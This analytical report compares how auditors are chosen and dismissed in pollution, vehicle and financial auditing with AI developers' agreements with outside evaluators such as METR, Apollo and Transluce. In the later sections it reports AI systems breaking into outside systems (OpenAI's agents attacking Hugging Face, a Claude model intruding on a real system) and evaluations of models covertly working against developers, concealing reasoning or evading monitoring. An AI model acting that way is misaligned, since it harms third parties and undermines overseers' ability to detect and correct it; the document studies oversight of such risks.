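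Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by a little under 0.1 percentage points, after the researchers allowed for the car's make, model, age, mileage and location. Because only 7% of cars failed, this amounts to passing roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The effect did not appear at garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and had no customers to lose. This makes it less likely that the effect arose because garages in busy areas taught each other how to manipulate the test. New garages, which had yet to build a customer base, were especially lenient when they faced competition.

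The researchers did not retest the cars, so they inferred leniency from pass rates. Other work on emissions testing also suggests leniency. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the change took effect. According to Bennett and colleagues, studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed.

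The New York results suggest that a fixed fee does not remove pressure if customers can go elsewhere, and that the threat of losing a client needn't be large to create it. In the earlier example, Tern's chance of renewal fell by far more than 11%. Government oversight did not solve the problem either, even though in 2010 the state inspected every facility at least once, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

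Competition had a similar effect on credit ratings. Bennett and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Becker and Milbourn, who found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the bond-rating market. Another 2011 study, by Strobl and Xia, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. According to Duflo and colleagues, the gap between the two ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

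These results could reflect bias at the agencies, or issuers selecting the most favourable of several honest ratings, as in Skreta and Veldkamp's model. A study by Griffin and Tang, also from 2011, suggests at least some bias. They examined one agency's ratings of securities built from bundles of debt. The agency's internal monitoring team judged the securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Since both teams worked for the same agency, the difficulty of the task can't fully explain the second team's error.

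### What carries over to AI

AI developers have the same power over their auditors that made it worthwhile for auditors in these markets to be lenient, so the finding most likely to carry over is that the same auditor reports differently under different arrangements. Many AI auditors are nonprofits whose staff care about the risks they study, and some take no money from developers, so they may well resist pressure better than commercial pollution auditors, though nobody has measured how much better.

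The small number of AI auditors makes it harder to copy the Gujarat system. In its first year the trial drew on 42 audit firms, all certified to do the same job. Freedman estimates that there are a few dozen AI auditors worldwide, and their skills differ widely. Only a handful may be able to judge, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If some of those have conflicts of interest and others are busy, there may be only one or two left to choose from at random.

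A market with few auditors could also have advantages. More competition made New York's garages more lenient, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in concentrated markets have stronger reasons to protect their reputations. They add that recent US experience shows concentration isn't enough without oversight. AI auditors also have far fewer clients than garages, so they probably face more pressure to please each one, even if they have fewer competitors.

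Auditors also need longer to learn about an AI developer than about a car or a textile plant. Duflo and colleagues recommend that a regulator assign auditors for more than a year at a time where this learning is costly. Longer assignments would preserve the auditor's knowledge of the company but also keep a poor auditor in place for longer.

Measurement is a more serious obstacle. In Gujarat, an engineer could return to the same chimney, usually within a couple of weeks, and measure the same pollutant with the same equipment. A large difference was good evidence that the audit was faulty. But two competent AI auditors may get different results because they wrote different prompts, gave the model different tools or spent more time trying to defeat its safeguards. A second auditor could repeat the first one's tests on an unchanged copy of the model, which would catch invented results and some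 careless mistakes, but would not reveal that the first auditor had chosen easy tests to please the developer.

Copying Gujarat's reward for accuracy would be risky for the same reason. Auditors there earned more when their readings matched those of the engineers. An AI auditor paid for agreeing with a second auditor might avoid unusual methods and drop a surprising but correct finding. The reward makes sense only when the second measurement is reliable.

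AI also lacks an accepted pass mark. In Gujarat, the limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, so the researchers could see that auditors' readings bunched just below it. An AI auditor is more likely to give a verdict in words, such as that safeguards are "inadequate" or "leave room for improvement". A reader who sees the milder phrase can't tell whether the auditor chose it under pressure or after an honest change of mind.

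Without standard conclusions, researchers would struggle to apply Lennox's method to AI. The method requires thousands of comparable opinions and hundreds of auditor changes, and the 449 AI evaluation reports that Casper and colleagues reviewed are far too few and too varied to supply them. Opinion shopping could be common in AI for some time before anyone had enough data to detect it this way.

A pass mark would probably help researchers detect pressure but could also increase it, because more would depend on whether a model passed. At present, a developer can often ignore an unwelcome finding. The Gujarat plants that cut their pollution were mainly those that faced severe penalties once the regulator had accurate readings. Limits on replacing auditors may therefore make AI audits more honest without making the models much safer, unless someone acts on the results.

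## How does company law limit the dismissal of financial auditors?

Much like AI developers, listed companies in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom choose and pay their own auditors, but the law limits how these companies can replace their financial auditors. EU law restricts the grounds for dismissal, US law relies mainly on public disclosure, and UK law lets the auditor address the shareholders.

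A hypothetical dispute helps to compare the rules. Calder, a listed company that makes pumps, ends its financial year on 31 December. On 20 January its auditor, Reed, objects to $40 million of sales because the pumps were still in Calder's warehouse on that date. Reed will issue a qualified opinion unless Calder removes the sales from its accounts. Calder's finance chief has already asked another audit firm, Sterne, which thinks the sales can stay. The chief executive wants to dismiss Reed and hire Sterne before Calder publishes its results.

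### The EU restricts the grounds

The current text of Article 38 of Directive 2006/43/EC requires member states to allow the dismissal of an auditor only on "proper grounds", which do not include a difference of opinion about an accounting treatment or an audit procedure (EUR-Lex, 2026). The original text, *Chapter IX Appointment and Dismissal* (2006), contained both rules. A 2014 amendment let some outsiders go to court, and a later one extended the exclusion to disagreements about sustainability reporting.

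The date on which a company can count a sale is a question of accounting treatment, so Calder can't lawfully dismiss Reed for its objection. Calder might cite another ground, such as a missed deadline or a laptop lost by someone on Reed's team. Article 38 does not define proper grounds or provide a test for recognising a pretext, which is a permitted reason given to hide a forbidden one. But if Calder dismisses Reed during its term, both must tell the authority that oversees auditors and adequately explain the reasons. The authority has good reason to ask questions if Calder cites the lost laptop while Reed describes a dispute over $40 million of sales.

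Each member state turns the directive into its own law, and the consequences of an improper dismissal vary. In Belgium, a company that ends an audit early without proper grounds owes compensation, according to *Opinion 2019/10* (2019) from IBR-IRE, the country's institute of registered auditors. A Belgian company in Calder's position might decide that compensation was worth paying if enough depended on this year's results. According to the Irish Statute Book, a vote to remove an auditor has no effect unless there are good and substantial grounds related to the auditor's conduct, so if Calder were Irish, Reed would still be its auditor.

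The 2014 amendment deals with the opposite problem, an auditor that managers want to keep. The oversight authority, or shareholders with at least 5% of the votes or capital, can ask a court to dismiss the auditor of a public-interest entity, such as a listed company or a bank, on proper grounds. A difference of opinion isn't enough here either. If Reed had accepted the $40 million of sales, shareholders who thought it too lenient would have needed evidence of a more serious problem, such as a conflict of interest.

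### The US requires disclosure

The current US rules on who controls the auditor followed the collapse of the energy company Enron in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. In February 2001, Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's internal accounting experts, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. In March, after Enron complained, Andersen took him off Enron matters, which removed a critic without Enron having to change its audit firm.

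Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Debevoise's *Governance Considerations for Replacing External Auditors* (2026) explains that Section 301 makes the audit committee directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing a listed company's auditor. Calder's chief executive therefore has to persuade the committee to dismiss Reed. This could be a real obstacle, since the committees that Lennox studied approved dismissals suspected of being opinion shopping less often than other dismissals. However, opinion shopping seems to have continued after the Act.

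Section 303 of the Act prohibits directors and officers from coercing, manipulating or misleading an auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule under this section in 2003, its examples of improper influence included threatening to cancel an audit, and trying to get a partner taken off it, because the auditor objects to the company's accounting. The second example is close to what happened to Bass. If Calder's chief executive told Reed to accept the sales or lose the audit, the threat could break the rule even if Reed refused.

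If the committee does agree to the dismissal, it needs no proper grounds. But Calder must file a public notice, called a Form 8-K, within four business days. It can't save the news for its annual report, even if that is due within days, according to Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*. Item 304 of Regulation S-K, reproduced in Deloitte's *Subpart 229.300*, governs what Calder must disclose:

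1. Calder reports that it dismissed Reed, when it did so, and whether the audit committee recommended or approved the decision.
2. Calder discloses whether Reed qualified its report on the accounts in either of the past two years.
3. Calder describes any disagreement during the past two financial years, or since then, that Reed would have mentioned in its audit report if it had not been resolved to Reed's satisfaction. Calder must include disagreements that the two sides later settled.
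4. Calder discloses whether it has allowed Reed to answer Sterne's questions about the disagreement fully, and explains any restriction.
5. Calder gives Reed a copy of these disclosures and asks for a letter stating whether Reed agrees with them. It then files the letter publicly.
6. When Calder hires Sterne, it discloses that it had already consulted Sterne about the disputed sales.

Item 304 does not require Calder to explain why it dismissed Reed. Investors learn about the dispute and the dismissal, but have to decide for themselves whether the dispute caused the dismissal.

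A company might try to dismiss its auditor before a doubt becomes a formal disagreement. Debevoise explains that a disagreement has to involve the people responsible for the accounts and the audit report, and that early differences of opinion don't count if further information resolves them. However, Item 304 also requires companies to disclose certain "reportable events". One is that the auditor had warned, even if not in writing, that the audit needed to expand significantly, and the issue remained unresolved. If Reed had only begun to suspect a problem and had told Calder that it needed to inspect the warehouse records, Calder might still have to disclose this.

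Calder may also have to disclose what its accounts would have looked like under Reed's approach if Sterne accepts the disputed sales and they still matter to the accounts when Calder files its annual report. Calder then gains much less by replacing Reed, because investors can see its results without the $40 million.

These requirements could change. The SEC asked for public comments on Regulation S-K in January 2026, and Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026) reports that the agency was most interested in specific ways to reduce immaterial disclosures.

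### The UK gives the auditor a hearing

Under *Companies Act 2006, Chapter 4* (2006), shareholders can remove an auditor at any time by a simple majority vote. They don't need proper grounds, but the procedure is slow and gives the auditor several chances to object. Whoever proposes the removal must normally give 28 days' notice, so a vote on Reed could not take place before the second half of February. Calder must send Reed the proposal immediately. Reed can write a reply, which Calder must send to every shareholder it invites to the meeting. If the reply comes too late, or Calder fails to send it, Reed can have it read out at the meeting. Reed can also speak there. A court can block the written reply only if satisfied that Reed is seeking needless publicity for defamatory claims.

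If the shareholders remove Reed, it has 14 days to send Calder a statement of its reasons for leaving. Calder must forward it to its shareholders or ask a court for permission not to. Reed sends a copy to the audit regulator and, unless the court intervenes, another to the companies registrar. An auditor that fails to send the statement commits an offence. Calder has 28 days to give the regulator its own account of the reasons, so the regulator can compare the two versions, as in the EU.

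The hearing does little for Reed if the chief executive owns 60% of the shares, because Reed can't win the vote. Section 994(1A), in *Part 30 Protection of members against unfair prejudice*, gives the other shareholders some protection by treating an auditor's removal as unfairly prejudicial to some of them if it was over a difference of opinion on accounting or audit procedure, or on any other improper ground. A shareholder can then ask a court for a remedy. Reed can't, because it isn't a shareholder, although the Act preserves any right it has to compensation. The UK therefore rules out dismissal on much the same ground as the EU but leaves it to shareholders to go to court.

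### What the new auditor has to ask

Under the US standard on initial audits, AS 2610, Sterne has to question its predecessor, Reed, before it finally accepts Calder as a client. It has to ask about the honesty of Calder's management, any disagreements over accounting or audit procedures, and why Reed thinks Calder is changing auditors. Client information is confidential, so Reed needs Calder's permission to answer. If Calder refuses or limits what Reed can discuss, Sterne has to ask why and consider whether to turn down the work.

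EU and UK law also require the outgoing auditor to give its successor access to relevant information about the company and its latest audit. In the UK, Sterne can read Reed's leaving statement as well. In *Driving more informative auditor resignation statements* (2022), ICAEW, the accountants' professional body in England and Wales, says a new auditor has no excuse for not reading one.

Sterne can hear all of Reed's concerns and still conclude that the sales belong in the accounts. But the conversation makes it harder for Sterne to claim later that it didn't know about the problem, and may preserve some of the knowledge that a company would otherwise lose by changing auditors.

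### Non-renewal and compulsory rotation

Calder could instead accept a qualified opinion this year and choose a different auditor when Reed's term ends. Article 38 does not restrict this, and its duty to notify the authority applies only when an auditor leaves during the term. Irish law goes further by requiring the company to believe that the change is in its best interests, and avoiding disclosure does not count as a proper reason. This requirement covers votes other than removal, which seem to include decisions not to reappoint an auditor.

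Other protections still apply when an auditor's term ends. In the US, a change of auditor triggers disclosure whatever the reason, according to Debevoise. In the UK, a proposal to appoint someone else at the end of the term also requires notice, and the outgoing auditor can still write to shareholders. The auditor of a listed company must give reasons for leaving even at the end of a term.

In countries that protect auditors only during their term, the length of the term matters a great deal. Belgian auditors serve three-year terms and French auditors normally serve six, so a Belgian auditor comes up for renewal twice as often.

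The EU also requires public-interest entities to change auditors periodically. Regulation 537/2014 normally limits an audit firm to ten years. Member states can extend this to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or to 24 if two firms audit it jointly. The departing firm can't return for four years. The UK kept similar limits after leaving the EU, with competing bids at least every ten years and a new firm after 20. The US requires the lead partner on an audit to rotate every five years but lets the firm stay. In 2011, its audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), consulted on requiring companies to change firms, but it later dropped the idea.

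Mandatory rotation is meant to stop an auditor from growing too close to its client, and a change of auditor that the law requires does not suggest a dispute. But rotation removes good auditors as well as bad ones, and their knowledge of the company goes with them, a loss Lennox warned about. An auditor on contracts shorter than the ten-year rotation period also still depends on its client to renew them for most of that period.

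Italy comes closer to removing that pressure. An audit firm serves a listed company for a single nine-year term and can't be reappointed until four years after it ends, so it has no renewal to lose by reporting an unwelcome finding. The company also needs proper grounds to dismiss the firm, so the finding should not end its term early. But a company may be stuck for years with a mediocre auditor that has done nothing bad enough to justify dismissal.

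### How often companies give the real reason

In the US, disclosure seems to reveal little about why companies dismiss their auditors. *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows* (Roddel, 2021) describes research by Jeffrey Burks and Jennifer Stevens on about 1,400 dismissals. Companies that reported disagreements or other auditor concerns were no more likely than others to correct their accounts later, though they should have been if companies disclosed their disputes reliably. Burks argues that companies disclose these concerns too rarely and inconsistently for the disclosures to predict anything.

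The date of the dismissal was more informative. Companies that dismissed their auditor in the second half of the financial year, or during the audit work after it ended, were roughly 40% more likely to correct their accounts later. If 10 in every 100 companies would normally make a correction, about 14 would do so after a late dismissal. Companies usually engage an auditor early in the year, so a late dismissal suggests that something went wrong within months. The companies that Lennox suspected of opinion shopping also dismissed their auditors later than others did. Yet companies in the newer study were no more likely to disclose a dispute when the dismissal was late, which makes it doubtful that they reported disputes fully.

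Some late changes of auditor happen because the auditor resigns. *Timing of auditor terminations and client firm risk* examined US changes of auditor from 2003 to 2014 and found that abrupt departures were more closely linked to risky clients than planned ones, and more likely to be resignations. Some auditors may have left because they no longer wanted to be associated with the client.

Companies' stated reasons for changing auditors can be hard to interpret. When a US Government Accountability Office survey asked companies why they had changed auditors (Q8), an estimated 40% gave a better working relationship as a reason, including 67% of large companies. A bad working relationship might mean that the auditor didn't return calls, or that it kept objecting to the accounts.

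Disclosure also has little effect on a company that doesn't care what investors think. Bloomberg Law's *Auditor-Hopping Is Rare, but 13 Small Companies Defy the Trend* (2024) identified 13 US public companies that had each hired and fired auditors more than seven times in a decade. All 13 traded below $1 a share.

UK auditors have a legal duty to explain why they are leaving, but their statements are often uninformative. Shareholders complained about this at a 2004 meeting of the Audit Quality Forum, according to ICAEW's *Shareholder involvement*. In 2019, Donald Brydon's government-commissioned review of auditing concluded that the vast majority of resignation statements contained little of substance. Brydon wanted auditors who resigned, or who declined to compete for the next contract, to answer specific questions, including whether they had disagreed with the audit committee and whether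 the company had withheld information. The government agreed in 2021 that the existing rules were failing, but as of November 2024 the Companies Act still didn't require auditors to answer these questions.

Members of Brydon's advisory board thought auditors wrote bland statements because they feared putting off future clients (Independent Review of the Quality and Effectiveness of Audit, *Advisory Board Minutes 16 Sep 2019*, 2019). Fear of lawsuits may have contributed, though ICAEW reported that its discussions with auditors did not support this. If those members were right, an auditor's other clients can make it less independent, contrary to DeAngelo's argument about reputation.

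An auditor's honest statement can still have a large effect. The board discussed a recent case in which an unusually full statement led the company's share price to fall and directors to resign. A right to speak can therefore expose a problem, but only if the auditor is willing to use it.

### Enforcement

There is much less evidence on how often anyone enforces these limits. The FRC's *Process for applying to the High Court for the dismissal* (2016) explains how the UK's audit regulator can ask the court to dismiss an auditor, but it does not show how often the regulator does so. This power also does not protect an auditor that the company wants to remove. Under section 994, a shareholder has to go to court over a harm that all shareholders may share, so many will probably hope someone else does it.

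Changing the disclosure rules may not achieve much without more checks on what companies report. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Auditing Advisory Committee Approves Recommendations*, a US advisory committee recommended better reporting of every change of auditor and wanted audit firms to tell the PCAOB when they replaced a lead partner early. But the SEC had already revised its disclosure rules several times over the decades, and Roddel reports that Burks and Stevens found these efforts ineffective.

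Burks and Stevens suggest that regulators should routinely ask about auditor dismissals when they examine companies' filings. The SEC already sends companies public letters with questions, though these normally concern only the accounts. In 2010 it asked Blue Wave Group why it had dismissed its auditor. The company replied that the auditor had misled it about its expertise, had been difficult to work with, and had assigned a student as the main contact. It said it had kept the auditor longer than it wanted to meet a filing deadline. These would be good reasons to dismiss an auditor if true, but a regulator would need to ask the auditor as well before accepting them.

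## What do AI developers' agreements with outside evaluators say?

AI developers have negotiated terms with each evaluator separately. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced agreements with embedded evaluators, auditors whose staff work inside the developer and can use some of its internal systems. The published accounts describe in some detail who can redact a report and who can talk to employees, but they don't cover who can end the work, for what reasons or with what notice. By contrast, a listed company that wants to drop its financial auditor may need proper grounds, a public filing or a shareholder vote, depending on the country.

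### The September pledges and the negotiations

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI laboratories, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Anthropic pledged to give such evaluators employee-level access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same on 12 September. His pledge followed news that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

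As reported, both pledges covered what evaluators could see but not how long they could stay. Employee-level access doesn't imply job security, since most American employers can dismiss an employee without giving a reason.

Reuters reported in mid-October that, in negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters, in a story carried by CNA, that the same information can be both crucial intellectual property and evidence about a model's risks. Some disputes over redaction are therefore likely even if both sides act in good faith.

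OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text of METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5. METR said this was not true of any other report on its website.

On 14 October 2026, METR published its own proposal for assessments inside AI companies. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about limits on access and about redactions. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* divides the work into three subjects:

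- what a developer's internal incidents reveal, and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse behaviour
- whether the developer's internal AI agents could get away with serious harm
- how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research

The terms that Reuters lists from the proposal would make interference easier to see but would not stop a developer from ending an assessment. Timely publication would help a little by shortening the time when the developer knows about a finding and the public doesn't.

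### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced its agreement the next day. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News.

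Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in talks.

The rules on dismissal matter more once a developer gives up its veto over publication, because it then has more reason to end the work before the auditor publishes a damaging report. Dismissal would suppress the findings only if the auditor then lost the right to publish them, and Reuters doesn't report whether the agreement allows publication after dismissal.

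Anthropic's redaction rights have also varied between projects. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published three weeks after the announcement, says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. That is much broader than the categories announced in October, though the two sides may have agreed on the review's terms earlier. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

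Anthropic is developing three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR, so far the only evaluator in the highest tier, has similar publication rights but much more access.

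SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review. Expanding them in stages is a sensible way to build trust with an organisation that will handle dangerous information, but it means Anthropic will read SecureBio's conclusions shortly before deciding whether to move it up a tier. SecureBio therefore has something to lose from an unwelcome finding, even if Anthropic never considers dropping it. The published accounts don't explain what an evaluator must do to move up, or whether Anthropic can move one down. If Anthropic moved METR to the lowest tier, it would regain a veto over METR's reports without dismissing METR.

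### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. OpenAI said the agreements also supported its commitments under a White House accord on superintelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company's intentions. They will assess four claims: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that it has not occurred when OpenAI uses the models internally, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports.

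OpenAI limits Apollo's access to the agreed claims and to particular models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, but has agreed not to hide data merely because it might be unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees can talk to Apollo, although Apollo can suggest names.

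Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule differs sharply from the private interviews METR had proposed. An employee who thinks a colleague is hiding a problem might not want OpenAI to know about the conversation. Apollo also can't publish information based on talks with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

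Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published the fullest account of its terms. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce has editorial control over its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will have access to at least one such model, and if it found a serious problem there, the report could not disclose it, whether or not OpenAI kept working with Transluce.

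OpenAI described its work with METR more tentatively, saying that it intended to conduct two assessments. The first would examine misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). METR would set its own priorities within the agreed limits. The second would test OpenAI's monitoring system, but OpenAI had only "preliminarily agreed" to it.

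Goodfire, by contrast, will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and notes a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. If Goodfire is closer to a consultant than an auditor, the case for limiting OpenAI's power to replace it is weaker, because companies normally change consultants when they want different help, and the public loses little. A rule against dismissing auditors would therefore have to define which engagements count as audits.

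### The terms side by side

The table compares the three agreements with the most detailed published terms, using accounts by Transluce, CNA, Mowshowitz and UA.News, and METR's description of its funding. "Not stated" means that the term doesn't appear in any of these sources, though the contract may still contain it.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
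| Choice of evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Approval of staff | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI approves each person and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. |
| Length | Not stated | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Payment | METR accepts none for its risk assessments. | Not stated | Transluce accepts none. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. |
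| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests and related records. OpenAI decides on requests for more. |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Disputes | METR can question redactions publicly. | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. | Transluce can appeal within OpenAI and to a board committee. |
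| Who can end the work | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Permitted reasons and notice | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The last two rows don't show whether the developers can dismiss these evaluators whenever they like. The contracts may contain detailed rules on this, but readers can't judge how secure an evaluator's position is without knowing them. Transluce left out any such rules, even though it said it wanted to be transparent about its working conditions. It plans to document those conditions in its final report using the evaluators' own AEF-1 standard.

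Transluce can appeal disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions, first to its contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take concerns directly to the committee, which will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

The committee appears to be weaker than a US audit committee, which appoints the auditor. Transluce says the committee hears complaints, but does not say whether OpenAI's managers would need its consent to end the pilot early or whether it could overrule them.

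Even a strong for-cause clause would do little to protect an evaluator in such short engagements. A clause that protected Tern for six weeks would cover about 3% of the value of its five years of expected work for Larkfield, and a four-month clause would cover about 8%. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore be finishing its first report around the time OpenAI decides how much access to give it next.

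METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* provides a rare example of published exit terms. Participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved what non-public information it could publish. A company could withdraw without any public announcement. This option may have persuaded hesitant companies to take part, but it also let a company leave unnoticed after an unwelcome finding. METR acknowledged that wanting to maintain relationships with the companies had influenced some of its judgement calls.

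An evaluator that loses its access can still test released models. METR occasionally does this without the developer's involvement, and lists three such evaluations from 2025, of models by the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. But an evaluator without access could not study unreleased models or a company's internal incidents, and studying these is the main reason for embedding evaluators.

### Would Apollo's redaction rule work for dismissals?

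Apollo's agreement with OpenAI contains the clearest published rule about unwelcome findings. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Suppose Apollo finds that a model concealed its reasoning in 40 out of 1,000 tests, and its draft includes confidential training code that explains why. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the code, but not to remove the number of tests just because it looks bad.

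Under the rule, OpenAI could still argue that the number is confidential too, and the word "simply" seems to permit a redaction made for both good and bad reasons. Apollo can then explain to readers how the redaction affects its conclusions, so they at least know to be careful.

A similar rule for dismissals would forbid OpenAI to dismiss Apollo simply because a finding was unfavourable, but it would be much harder to apply. Anyone with the full report can check whether a redacted passage really contains a trade secret, whereas a dismissal can rest on anything that happened during the engagement. When six people work inside a company for four months, somebody will probably miss a deadline, annoy a manager or mishandle a document. OpenAI would nearly always have another reason to cite, so a rule against dismissing Apollo "simply" because of a finding might prevent very few dismissals.

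Some of those other reasons would be serious. METR's *Updates* summarises two security incidents that METR disclosed in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models; in the other, they probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. A developer could reasonably end an engagement over a worse incident of this kind. It could also overlook a minor one for months, then cite it after receiving an unwelcome draft.

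A developer can also dismiss an evaluator before it has found anything. For example, if Apollo asked for more records of a suspicious training run in the second month of a project, and OpenAI ended the project the next day, Apollo would not have concluded anything yet, so a rule that mentions only findings might not apply. The rule would have to cover an evaluator's questions as well as its conclusions.

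A wrongful dismissal would also be harder to correct than a wrongful redaction. Apollo could restore a sentence that OpenAI wrongly removed and publish a corrected report, but if OpenAI wrongly dismissed Apollo, the training run might be over and the model released before anyone settled the dispute. A dismissed evaluator may also have no report in which to explain what happened, while a redacted report still reaches the public with Apollo's explanation attached. METR told Reuters that its report on Anthropic would openly describe the limits on its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. That promise helps readers only if METR stays long enough to write the report or can publish one after it leaves.

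### METR's unwelcome findings about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports provide some evidence of how a developer treats an auditor that criticises it. METR (2026) concluded in May that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected in particular to the sample size and question framing of a survey of how people at Anthropic used a model.

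Anthropic kept working with METR. By August it was assembling records of its models' behaviour to share with METR, and it found some that its own search for security incidents had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says these records led the company to a fourth case in which a Claude model had broken into a real outside system. Preparing for an outside review thus helped Anthropic find a problem before METR had reported anything.

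METR's October review (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026) concerned the risk that Anthropic's models might act against the company's intentions in high-stakes settings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case through eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

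The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had read an internal version containing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could not check that opinion against the examples.

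Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, because METR had begun the work before the October agreement, but it redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not change any conclusions during the publication review. This is good evidence that Anthropic did not censor the final draft, but weaker evidence that the veto had no effect, because reviewers who know about a veto may soften their wording before the developer sees anything. The published wording was harsh enough to make that less of a worry.

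METR continued to work with Anthropic. On 5 November it published its review of the section on automated research in the same August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published seven evaluations, reviews or security tests of Anthropic's models and practices, and it gained its widest access after the critical review in May.

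This record counts against the idea that Anthropic drops auditors as soon as they criticise it. But other developers may behave differently, and METR is unusually hard to replace. It is well known, few organisations can do the same work, and reporters would probably notice if it left. A developer could drop a small evaluator from the lowest tier with much less attention. In both autumn reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low, which may have made the criticism easier to accept. METR has not yet published a review under these arrangements that calls the risk unacceptably high.

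Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic has filed its S-1, the document a company submits to US regulators before selling shares to the public. Once the shares are publicly traded, an unwelcome finding could lower their price, giving Anthropic more to gain from a milder auditor.

### The dispute over the terms

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that talking to employees matters because it shows evaluators what they have missed. Transluce supports part of this criticism, saying its own access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

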